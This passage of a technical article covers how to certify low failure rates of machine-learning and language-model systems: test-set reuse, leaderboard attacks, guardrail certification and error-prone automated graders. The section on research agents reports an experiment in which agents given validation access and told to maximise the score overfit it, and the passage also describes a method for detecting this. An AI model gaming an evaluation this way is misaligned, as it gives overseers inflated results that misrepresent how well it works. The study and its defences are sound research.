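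Three of the same researchers, Alexandre Bayle, Janson and Mackey, proved in 2025 that the problem can arise even in a simple setting. They studied a form of least squares that moves every fitted weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest weights to exactly zero. The procedure is stable enough to give a valid interval for its own error, but a comparison of two versions of it does not meet the corresponding stability condition. The stability of each procedure is therefore not enough to justify a cross-validated comparison. A company that wants to compare two finished models can avoid this problem by running both on the same fresh test cases.

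### A limit on evaluating a learning procedure

Luo and Barber showed in 2024 that no method can, in general, bound a procedure's expected error without assuming stability, unless the tester has far more data than one training set contains. Their result covers any method that treats the procedure as a black box, running it on data and observing the models it produces.

Suppose a procedure always produces perfect models from n training cases, and a tester wants to certify that its expected error is below 0.1%. Now suppose a second procedure behaves identically unless its training set contains one particular rare record, when it produces a model that always fails. If 0.1% of training sets contain that record, the second procedure's expected error is at least 0.1%, so a valid 95% method may certify it at most 5% of the time.

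If the tester has only n cases, there is a 99.9% chance that they don't include the rare record. The tester then can't distinguish the two procedures, assuming there are too many possible records to find the harmful one by guessing. The method can therefore certify the perfect procedure at most 5%/0.999, or 5.005%, of the time. A tester who ignored the data and issued certificates at random 5% of the time would do almost as well.

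With enough data for r separate training sets, each set in effect counts as a single test of the procedure, and the limit rises to 5%/0.999ʳ. It reaches 100% only when r is about 2,995, which takes about nine million cases if each training set has 3,000. Certifying one finished model at the same level takes only 2,995 fresh cases without a failure.

Luo and Barber also found that a stability assumption removes this limit only if it is so strong that the procedure produces almost the same model from every training set. This is compatible with the theorem of Bayle and colleagues, which is about the average error of the particular models that cross-validation trained.

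### Ten folds without an error

Suppose the company's ten-fold cross-validation finds no errors in 3,000 messages. The company still can't use the rule of three to claim that the final model's failure rate is below 0.1%, because it trained that model on all 3,000 messages and tested it on none of them.

The final model may be much worse than the fold models. Suppose the company uses a language model and "trains" it by pasting the labelled messages into its instructions, which end with a definition of a refund request. The instructions fit within the model's length limit with 2,700 messages but not with 3,000, so the software cuts off the definition. All ten fold models could pass every test while the final model fails often.

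The repairs described above don't help either. When there are no errors, nested cross-validation, the corrected formula and the stability-based interval all give an estimated variance of zero.

The betting method described earlier can bound the average error of the ten fold models without assuming stability. If a fold model has a failure rate of p, it passes its 300 tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, so a fair bet on a clean result pays 1/(1 − p)³⁰⁰ dollars for each dollar staked. If the gambler stakes ten cents on each fold, her average final wealth is one dollar, however strongly the folds depend on each other. As before, her chance of reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%. If all ten folds are clean and the models' average failure rate is p̄, she ends up with at least 1/(1 − p̄)³⁰⁰ dollars, because the payout is a convex function of p. That amount reaches 20 dollars when p̄ is about 0.99%,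 so ten clean folds show that p̄ is below 0.99% with 95% confidence.

This is no lower than the bound from a single clean fold of 300. The company could have picked one fold in advance, trained on the other 2,700 messages and deployed that model with the same 0.99% bound, after one training run instead of eleven.

If it prefers the final model, it can check how often the two models disagree, which doesn't require labels. The final model can fail on a new message only if the fold model also fails or the two give different answers. If the two models agree on all 3,000 fresh messages, their rate of disagreement is below 0.12% with 97.5% confidence. The fold model's own bound at that confidence is 1.22%, so by the union bound the final model's failure rate is below 1.35% with 95% confidence. This works for a program that sorts messages into categories, but it is less useful for free-form answers,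 which usually differ in wording even when both are correct.

To claim 0.1%, the company still needs about 3,000 fresh labelled messages and no errors on them.

### When cross-validation is the better choice

With only 100 labelled cases, a 10% holdout contains ten cases, and even if the model makes no errors on them, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 26%. Cross-validation uses all 100 cases and can give a much more precise estimate if errors are fairly common. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, intervals from a 20% holdout were more than twice as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation, while intervals from nested cross-validation were usually 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary ones. A researcher who wants to know whether a method's error rate is nearer 10% or 30% would do better with nested cross-validation than with a 20-case test.

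Cross-validation is also more relevant than a held-out test when the training procedure matters more than any one model. If the company retrains its message filter every week, a held-out test certifies only this week's version. Cross-validation estimates how well such versions do on average, but the estimate comes with no guarantee unless the company makes assumptions about the procedure.

A developer with enough data can use both methods. She first sets aside a test set, uses cross-validation on the remaining cases to choose the learning procedure and its settings, and trains the final model on all of those cases. She then runs that model once on the test set and computes the exact binomial bound.

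## What happens when the same test set is used repeatedly?

A held-out bound is valid for a system that its developer fixed before seeing any results on the test set. In practice, the first version often fails, and the developer changes it and tests the new version on the same questions. The bound then needs a correction that depends on how much the developer could learn from the earlier results. With very little feedback, doubling the number of questions may be enough, but a developer who can see the questions and answers can pass the test with a system that has no skill.

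### Choosing among candidates fixed in advance

Suppose the company writes K versions of its chatbot's instructions before the test, runs them all on the same n questions and picks one after seeing the results. The Occam bound with equal weights covers this case. For a version without failures, it is

ln(K/δ)/n,

compared with ln(1/δ)/n for a single version. At 95% confidence, the 1,000 versions in the earlier example take 3.3 times as many questions as one, and a million versions would take only 5.6 times as many. The company can pick its favourite for any reason, such as tone or cost, because the bounds hold for every version at once.

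*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies this correction to guardrails, which are filters that block malicious requests or unsafe answers. The paper's guardrail is an ordinary language model with a prompt, a set of instructions on what to block. The aim is to let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target, with 90% confidence. The simpler of the paper's two procedures, CPS, works as follows.

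1. An automatic optimiser writes 20 prompts, using only training data.
2. Each prompt gets an exact binomial bound on its missed-attack rate, computed from separate certification examples with an allowed chance of error of 10%/20, or 0.5%.
3. Among the prompts whose bound is below the target, CPS picks the one that lets through the most harmless certification examples.

The correction has a large effect when examples are scarce. One collection had 149 attacks for certification. With a target of 10%, a single prompt fixed in advance could miss up to nine of them and still be certified, but with 20 candidates the limit drops to five. CPS was tested on detecting injected instructions in twelve settings, which combined two language models, two collections and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. It certified nothing in four of them. In the other eight, the chosen prompt's missed-attack rate on untouched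 test data was below the target.

A developer can avoid the correction by using half of the questions to choose a version and the other half to certify it. If the chosen version has no failures, splitting doubles the bound on its failure rate, however many candidates there were. At 95% confidence, correcting for 20 candidates also doubles the bound, so splitting gives a smaller bound when there are more than 20 candidates, provided that half of the questions are enough to find a good one.

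### A high score without any skill

The ln K correction assumes that the developer wrote all the candidates before the test. When the developer reuses the test set adaptively, later candidates depend on earlier results, so the number of submissions no longer measures the risk.

Suppose a program is tested on whether it can identify refund requests among 300 customer messages, about half of which are refund requests. Someone who has never seen the messages can get a good score in three steps.

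1. Submit 300 answer sheets filled in by tossing coins, and note the score of each.
2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half.
3. For each message, take the majority vote of the 300 sheets.

A random sheet's score typically differs from 50% by two or three percentage points by luck. After the reversals, the sheets are right on these messages about 52.3% of the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n messages, the expected score is about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. This comes to 79% for 300 sheets and 99% for 2,550. On new messages, the same method is right half the time. Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015.

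The attack is quicker if the tester reports exact scores. The attacker submits one sheet, then changes one answer at a time, and each change in the score reveals a correct answer. After 301 submissions she knows all 300 answers. Her next sheet has no errors, so the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1%, although she has learned nothing about new messages.

Honest developers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale, because checking variables against held-out data looks like good practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier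 scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%.

### Patching the failures and testing again

Suppose the refund chatbot gets three of its 300 questions wrong. The company adds the right answers to those three questions to the instructions, runs the same 300 questions again and finds no failures. It might now want to claim a failure rate below 1%.

The clean rerun doesn't support this claim, because it would have happened at any failure rate. A chatbot that failed on 90 of the 300 questions would also pass after 90 such patches, and would still fail on about 30% of new questions. The usual formula is valid only if bad systems rarely get clean results. Here they always do, so the chance of a false certificate can be 100% instead of 5%.

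The useful evidence comes from the first run, where three failures in 300 questions give a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the original chatbot's failure rate. This bound applies to the patched version only if the patch can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, but adding text to a language model's instructions can do that.

The old questions are still useful during development, because a failure on the rerun shows that the patch didn't work or broke something else. To certify the patched chatbot at 1%, the company needs about 300 new questions, just as testers have to restart the count of failure-free tests after software is repaired.

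### Counting what the feedback can reveal

A tester can make reuse safe by limiting feedback. Suppose the company submits up to 20 versions of the chatbot, one at a time, and an outside tester runs each on the same hidden questions and replies only "pass" or "fail". A version passes if it has no failures. The company may follow any strategy and use any other data.

To count the versions that could arise, hold fixed everything that does not depend on the hidden questions, including the company's habits and any coin tosses. The first version is then settled. There are two possible second versions, one for each reply to the first, and four possible third versions. Over T rounds, the number of versions is

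1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

The hidden questions determine which of these versions the company writes, but not what each version contains. So the tester can treat them all as candidates fixed in advance and set K to 2^T.

If the company stops at the first pass, far fewer versions are possible. It writes a fifth version only if the first four fail, so only one fifth version is possible. T rounds therefore allow T possible versions, so K = T. The table shows the effect of 20 rounds at 95% confidence.

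| Feedback from the hidden test | Possible versions | Bound with no failures | Questions needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 1 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| Pass/fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 6.0/n | 6,000 |
| Pass/fail, continuing after a pass | about 1 million | 16.9/n | 16,900 |
| Exact number of failures each time | about n¹⁹ | (19 ln n + 3.0)/n | 238,000 |

Stopping at the first pass requires no more questions than choosing among 20 versions written in advance, and fewer than drawing new questions for every attempt. With new questions, the company would still have 20 chances to pass by luck, so each test would need 6,000 questions to keep the overall chance of a false certificate at 5%. Twenty attempts could use 120,000 questions, instead of the 6,000 needed when reusing one test set.

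Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule. If the feedback has at most M possible values, and for each value the resulting system would get a false bound with probability at most β, then the overall chance of a false bound is at most M·β. Their SparseValidate procedure uses this rule to answer many yes/no queries about a held-out set. It stops after B answers that indicate a problem, so m queries can produce at most about m^B different sequences of answers. When B is small, this is far fewer than the 2^m sequences possible without the stopping rule.

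The same counting gives a bound on the patched chatbot's failure rate from the rerun, if the patch depends only on the three questions that failed. There are 4,455,100 ways to choose three questions out of 300, and for each choice the other 297 are a fair test of the resulting patch. Dividing δ by this number gives a bound of about 6%, more than twice the bound from the first run. The correct bound is slightly higher, because the company didn't know in advance that there would be three failures.

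### Thresholdout

Developers usually want a score, not just a pass/fail reply. Dwork and colleagues designed the Thresholdout algorithm to give numerical answers while revealing little about the held-out set. The developer has full access to a training set and can ask for any average of values between 0 and 1, such as a model's error rate. For each query, the algorithm takes these steps.

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
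2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, return the training average. A little random noise in the threshold blurs the comparison.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with random noise added, and take one unit from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

As long as the developer's models don't overfit, she learns only that her training scores are about right. When one does overfit, the noise limits how much any single held-out case can affect the answer. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting personal records, and it prevents the developer from piecing together the held-out answers as the attacker did above.

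Answering m queries with an error of at most τ requires a held-out set whose size grows roughly in proportion to √B · ln(m)/τ², where B is the maximum number of queries that can reveal overfitting. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in the size of the held-out set if B is small. In the simulation with 10,000 meaningless variables, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set, and its reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true 50%.

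But that simulation used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's own constants, answering 20 queries to within one percentage point, with a budget of one, takes about 113 million held-out cases at 95% confidence. The pass/fail scheme can certify a failure rate below 1% after 20 rounds with about 1,700 cases. Thresholdout is meant for the harder problem of estimating any average, high or low, and is a poor choice for certifying a low failure rate.

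*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares how fast the test set must grow with the number of queries m. For queries fixed in advance, it grows with ln m, so going from 100 queries to 10,000 doubles the test set. If the tester answers adaptive queries with exact averages, it grows in proportion to m in the worst case, and the same increase in queries multiplies it by 100. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces the growth to about √m, or a factor of about 10. These figures leave aside smaller logarithmic factors. The paper also gives an algorithm that nearly restores logarithmic growth for adaptive queries, but its running time is exponential in the number of variables.

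### The Ladder

Most readers of a competition's leaderboard only want to know the best result so far, so the leaderboard doesn't have to score every submission accurately. Blum and Hardt used this in 2015 to design the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm.

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Compute each new submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If it beats the best published result by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
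4. Otherwise, repeat the old best result.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with steps of one percentage point there can be at most about 100 improvements. A history lists when the improvements came and what the rounded scores were. The number of possible histories grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of submissions k, so its logarithm, and therefore the required test set size, grows no faster than ln k. In the coin-tossing attack, few sheets would beat the record by a full step, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the others.

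Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version that replies only "improved" or "not improved", which is one bit. The first submission always counts as an improvement. With up to 50 submissions, the model at the seventh improvement therefore depends on which of the remaining 49 submissions were the second through seventh improvements, which gives about 14 million possibilities. With 5,000 test cases, the 95% Hoeffding margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. If the seventh model made no errors, the exact binomial bound on its error rate, using the same 14 million possibilities, would be 0.43%.

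### Why old benchmarks held up

Researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years without adding noise to the scores. The worst-case theory suggests that the results should by now be misleading. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of this on Kaggle, a website for data-analysis competitions, where scores on the reused public test set were often better than scores on a final set used once.

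Later studies were more reassuring. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting. That year, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept their ranking. A difference between the old and new images explained most of the drop, and repeated use of the old test sets explained little.

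Researchers have offered several explanations.

- **Similar models.** Mania and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that models for the same benchmark tend to make the same predictions. If two models agree on nearly every case, testing the second reveals little that the first didn't, so the effective number of candidates is small.
- **Many classes.** Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that overfitting by reuse is harder when there are many possible answers. On a yes/no question, a wrong guess reveals the right answer. On an ImageNet question with 1,000 options, it rules out only one of them.
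- **Attention to clear improvements.** Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to convincing new records behave as if they were using the Ladder.

These findings support using benchmarks to compare models. They are less helpful for certification, because certification depends on the absolute failure rate, and the absolute rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did change. A guardrail that can only answer "block" or "allow" also lacks the protection that having many classes provides.

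### Research agents that reuse a validation set

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of training a model, checking its score and trying again. Bertran and colleagues used them to test another explanation, that successful strategies can be described in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test cases. An "explorer" agent improved models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and could query a validation set for scores. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third built a model from only this summary and the training data.

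In 38 of 41 cases where the explorer reached a new best score, the third agent's model matched that score or came within 5% of it. On all eight tasks, explorers that received one-bit feedback did at least as well on separate held-out data as explorers that saw full scores.

The researchers also tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the held-out score. Models rebuilt from short summaries lost this advantage. Using a failed rebuild as a sign of overfitting identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. The experiment therefore supports optimism about agents that see only scores, and failed rebuilds offer a practical warning of overfitting in agents that can see the validation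 cases.

The formal guarantee from the summary is much weaker, and it covers the rebuilt model, not the explorer's model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, counting every possible 32-token summary adds about 380 to ln(1/δ). Even if the rebuilt model made no errors on 5,000 validation cases, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 7%.

### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a model's training settings, such as the learning rate, by test-set score. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 settings at random and compared the one with the best test score to the one with the best score on a separate validation set.

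Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually only slightly. On the three benchmarks in the main analysis, for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10, both methods picked equally good settings, almost always the same ones. Rankings hardly changed when everyone tuned on the test set. The paper concludes that the practice is relatively harmless for comparisons and that researchers should report it openly.

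This result fits the theory better than it may seem to. The settings were drawn at random, independently of earlier scores, so each run was a choice among 30 candidates fixed in advance. Choosing among 30 candidates raises the bound for a model with no test failures from 3.0/n to 6.4/n. The experiment did not test adaptive search, for which the theory predicts serious problems.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

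The Ladder protects a leaderboard that has a single ranking. Many language-model benchmarks report scores on several tasks and leave readers to decide how much each task matters. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting scores this way can remove the protection.

Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the third model's average error is 50%, which doesn't beat the second's 40%, so the Ladder would publish nothing new. But the third model is the best one for a reader who cares only about the second task, so a leaderboard that serves every reader has to publish its result. With more tasks, a model has more ways to be the best for some reader, and each result published gives developers more feedback.

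The paper proves that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set still needs to grow only with ln k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of ln k, the test set must grow with √k, as it must for general adaptive queries. Few criteria are enough to reach this rate, because ln k is only about 10 for 32,768 submissions.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Each submission was a router that sent every question to one of two language models at random, like the coin-tossing answer sheets, and a majority vote combined the routers at the end. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. In one version, she saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, she saw a router's task scores whenever no earlier submission had beaten it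 on all tasks.

In 95% of trials with task scores, averaged over the four benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials with overall records alone. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and the paper does not establish how often the same thing happens in ordinary development. Still, the results show that good experience with single-score leaderboards is weak evidence about benchmarks with many scores.

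### Certifying a system while it improves

An adaptive search can keep its guarantee if it receives only limited information from the test set. Jawad and colleagues' second procedure, CRISP, limits information this way while rewriting guardrail prompts over 20 rounds in response to earlier certification results. For each new prompt, CRISP first computes a bound from training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the target. If the certification set then gives a lower bound than the training data did, the search receives only the training bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise, the search receives a rounded version of the certification result, and CRISP makes later bounds stricter to account for the extra information.

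CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve settings, including the four where CPS had failed. One experiment was also repeated on 50 random splits of the data with targets of 20% and 30%, for a total of 100 runs. CRISP certified no prompt in one run, and in the other 99 the missed-attack rate on the test data was below the target.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes *REUSE*, a similar scheme for agents that modify themselves. It is designed so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every modification accepted over the whole run is a real improvement. Each round works as follows.

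1. The agent proposes K modified versions of itself, using development data and the earlier decisions.
2. The tester runs each version and the current one on the same hidden tasks, and counts the tasks on which only one of the two succeeds. If the new version is no better, it wins each of these with a chance of at most one half, like a coin toss.
3. If a version wins too often for this to be plausible luck, the tester accepts it. If several qualify, the tester takes the one with the largest gain.
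4. The agent learns only which version the tester accepted, if any.

The standard of evidence rises as the run goes on. If the tester has accepted p modifications before round t, there are (t − 1 choose p)·K^p possible histories, each followed by K comparisons. REUSE divides α among all these comparisons and also among the possible values of t and p. With α = 5%, K = 8 proposals per round, and each share split equally between the coin-toss test and an estimate of the gain, a version that never loses to the current one needs 11 wins in the first round. In round 100, after five accepted modifications, it needs 69.

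In the experiment, a language model made up to eight proposals a round, for 200 rounds, to improve a program that classifies types of forest, with 2,000 or 10,000 hidden cases. Under acceptance rules modelled on current self-improving systems or on other statistical tests, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on a separate set of 50,000 cases. With REUSE the figure was 0%, and the final program's accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. This is a reason for optimism about automated improvement under strict feedback, though it comes from one classification task.

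### What changes when failures are rare

None of these experiments tried to certify a failure rate near zero. The lowest target for the guardrails was 10%, and the other studies measured scores, rankings or improvements. Inflating a score by half a percentage point hardly matters when two models differ by five points, but half a point is five times the permitted failure rate if the target is 0.1%.

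Comparing versions also becomes harder when failures are rare. If the current system fails on 0.1% of cases, it fails on about ten of 10,000 hidden ones. A perfect successor could then win only about ten comparisons, but REUSE requires eleven in its first round. Even if REUSE accepted an improvement, the result would not show how low the new failure rate is.

The counting argument works at any failure rate, because it uses the exact binomial bound and changes only δ. A company can certify a 0.1% failure rate within 20 attempts using 6,000 hidden questions, if it finds its bugs on other data and stops at the first pass. The tester must reply only "pass" or "fail". If the tester also said whether each failing version had come close, there would again be about a million possible versions, and the test would need 16,900 questions.

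## What can be certified when an automated grader makes mistakes?

An automated grader lets a tester run millions of cases, but every failure the grader misses counts as a pass. People have to label some outputs to find out how often that happens, and for low failure rates, the number of these labels limits the guarantee far more than the number of graded outputs does.

Suppose the company wants to certify that its refund chatbot fails at most once in a million answers, and it has a second language model grade three million answers. The grader's specificity is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, or about 3,000 answers. At the target rate, the three million answers would contain only about three real failures. If the company counted every flag as a failure, its 95% upper bound would be about 0.103%, about a thousand times the target.

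False alarms are the smaller problem, because people can check 3,000 flagged answers in about 50 hours. Missed failures are harder to deal with, since nobody checks the answers the grader passed. A grader that passed everything would raise no false alarms, but it would give every system a perfect score.

Better graders make fewer mistakes but still make some. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that changing the grading model can change the scores given to the same responses. Stronger graders were less biased towards long answers and answers in a particular position, but the bias did not disappear. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for twelve such biases, including a preference for answers that appeal to authority, and found them even in strong models.

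### Correcting the flag rate

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, she can correct for them. Let s be its sensitivity, c its specificity and f the share of outputs that it flags. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, so

f = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

p = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

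Suppose the company also wants to know what share of the chatbot's answers leave out a step the customer needs. The true share is 10%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for this kind of failure. It flags 9% of answers correctly and 4.5% wrongly, or 13.5% in all. The correction gives (13.5% − 5%)/0.85, which is 10%.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in f or c, tenfold when J is 0.1.

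The correction is of little use for very rare failures. In the test of three million answers, the tester would have to subtract a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to measure a failure rate of 0.0001%. If the grader's specificity were 99.91% instead of the assumed 99.9%, her estimate would be off by a hundred times the failure rate she is trying to measure. Even if she knew the specificity exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 55 from one such test to the next, far more than the three real failures she is trying to detect.

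### Adding a small set of human labels

In practice, the tester has to estimate the grader's errors from outputs that people have labelled. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this without estimating s and c separately. The grader scores n outputs, and both people and the grader score a further m outputs drawn at random from the same distribution. With a verdict of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

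PPI estimate = grader's average on the n outputs + average of (human verdict − grader verdict) on the m outputs.

The second term is p − f on average, whatever mistakes the grader makes, so the sum is right on average. Its variance is

f(1 − f)/n + (D − (p − f)²)/m,

where D is the share of outputs on which people and the grader disagree. The first part shrinks as the grader scores more outputs. The second part depends only on how often the grader is wrong and how many outputs people have labelled.

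Suppose the grader flags 13.5% of 100,000 answers as incomplete. On another 1,000 answers, it flags 140, while people find 104 incomplete. The PPI estimate of the incomplete rate is 13.5% + (10.4% − 14.0%), or 9.9%.

This method can do worse than the human labels alone if the grader is poor, because it always gives the grader's verdicts full weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ to fix this:

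PPI++ estimate = human average on the m outputs + λ · (grader's average on the n outputs − grader's average on the m outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. For yes/no verdicts, the best λ is close to the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the rate among passed ones. Here those rates are 66.7% and 1.2%, so λ is about 0.65. The grader flagged a slightly larger share of the labelled answers than of the 100,000, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain more failures than usual. PPI++ therefore lowers the human-label estimate from 10.4% to 10.1%.

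The table compares the methods when the true rate is 10%, with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 graded answers.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate | Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.95 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.86 points | 1,230 |
| PPI | 0.74 points | 1,640 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 points | 2,230 |

The grader's raw flag rate has a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, but it is 3.5 points too high.

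Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this order holds in general for large samples, with PPI having a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions about the grader.

### How many labels can a grader save?

In the example, 1,000 labels do the work of about 2,230. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes/no verdicts on randomly sampled outputs, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

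1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. Grading more outputs only brings the tester closer to this limit. For the company's grader, ρ² is 0.56 and the limit is 2.26.

They also proved that the limit is at most two if the grader is wrong at least as often as the system fails. This can be shown using the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For any grader that does better than chance, ρ² is at most sensitivity times precision. The grader's errors are missed failures and false alarms, so if they are at least as numerous as the system's failures, there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures. At most half of the flags are then correct, so ρ² is at most one half.

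This condition is very demanding at low failure rates. If a chatbot fails on one answer in 1,000, a grader has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 answers to save more than half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a tenfold saving requires a grader that errs no more than a fifth as often as the system fails. The company's grader, with its 95% specificity, errs far too often. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would make 1,000 human labels only as informative as about 1,015 without it. Ordinary PPI with this grader would have about 48 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

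High agreement with people doesn't help either. A grader that passes every answer agrees with people on 99.9% of this chatbot's answers, but its verdicts contain no information about which ones fail.

In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that automated grading cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. Graders have improved since then, but so have the systems they grade, and the limit on this reduction depends on how good the grader is relative to the system.

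Testers can get around the twofold limit by looking for failures that are easier to recognise than to avoid. For example, a program can check the refund period a chatbot quotes against a database, even if the chatbot often gets it wrong. Having the grader report a probability instead of a yes/no verdict also raised the savings somewhat, but not above twofold for the strongest models tested.

Another option is to accept some bias in return for lower variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most likely. They restrict the two grader rates to 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs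 alike. A version that grouped outputs by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

These gains are useful for an estimate, but a certificate has to account for the bias. When failures are rare, the method also has little data for estimating the grader's sensitivity. If the labelled set contains no failures, the central 75% interval for the sensitivity runs from 12.5% to 87.5% for every grader. This range comes entirely from the uniform prior, so using it would mean assuming without evidence that the grader catches at least 12.5% of failures.

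### Testing whether the rate is below a target

A certificate needs a bound or a test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for the grader's mistakes. It certifies that a failure rate is below a target τ as follows.

1. Estimate s and c from the human-labelled set, which contains m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs.
2. Calculate the flag rate that the grader would produce if the failure rate were exactly τ, which is f* = s·τ + (1 − c)(1 − τ).
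3. Subtract a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, this is 1.645 times the square root of f*(1 − f*)/n + τ²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − τ)²·c(1 − c)/m₀.
4. Certify the system if the observed flag rate is below the result.

If the company wants to show that fewer than 12% of answers are incomplete, f* is 15.2%. With 100 failures among 1,000 labelled answers, the margin is 1.2 points, so the grader must flag fewer than 14.0% of the 100,000 answers for the chatbot to pass. It flagged 13.5%, so the chatbot passes.

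Feng and colleagues tried the test on two collections of toxic or offensive comments and on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The test kept the rate of false certificates at about 5%. When the grader was accurate, it certified good systems more often than human labels alone did, but PPI usually did better still. None of the practical methods matched a test that used the exact values of s and c. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and a larger set of human labels narrows it.

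The paper describes its 5% limit as valid for finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled failures. If a chatbot fails on 0.1% of answers, 1,000 labels will contain about one failure, far too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity. The test and the usual PPI intervals both rely on a normal approximation that breaks down near zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a possible remedy.

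Their own condition for when the grader helps leads to the same conclusion. For a system with a failure rate of 0.1%, a target of 0.2% and a grader with 90% sensitivity, the human labels alone are more likely to certify the system, even if the grader's specificity is 99.9%.

### An audit for rare failures

For rare failures, the tester can use the grader to sort outputs and leave the verdicts to people. She does this in two stages.

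1. The grader scores n outputs, and people check every one that it flags.
2. People also check h outputs drawn at random from those that the grader passed.

The first stage removes the false alarms, and only the second provides evidence about missed failures. If people find no failures in either stage, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/h.

To see why, let a be the probability that an output is a failure and the grader flags it, and b the probability that it is a failure and the grader passes it. Then p = a + b. The chance of finding no failures in the first stage is (1 − a)ⁿ. Among passed outputs, the failure rate is b divided by the share that the grader passes, which is at most 1 − a. The chance that both stages are clean is therefore at most

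(1 − a)ⁿ · (1 − b/(1 − a))ʰ ≤ (1 − a − b)ʰ = (1 − p)ʰ,

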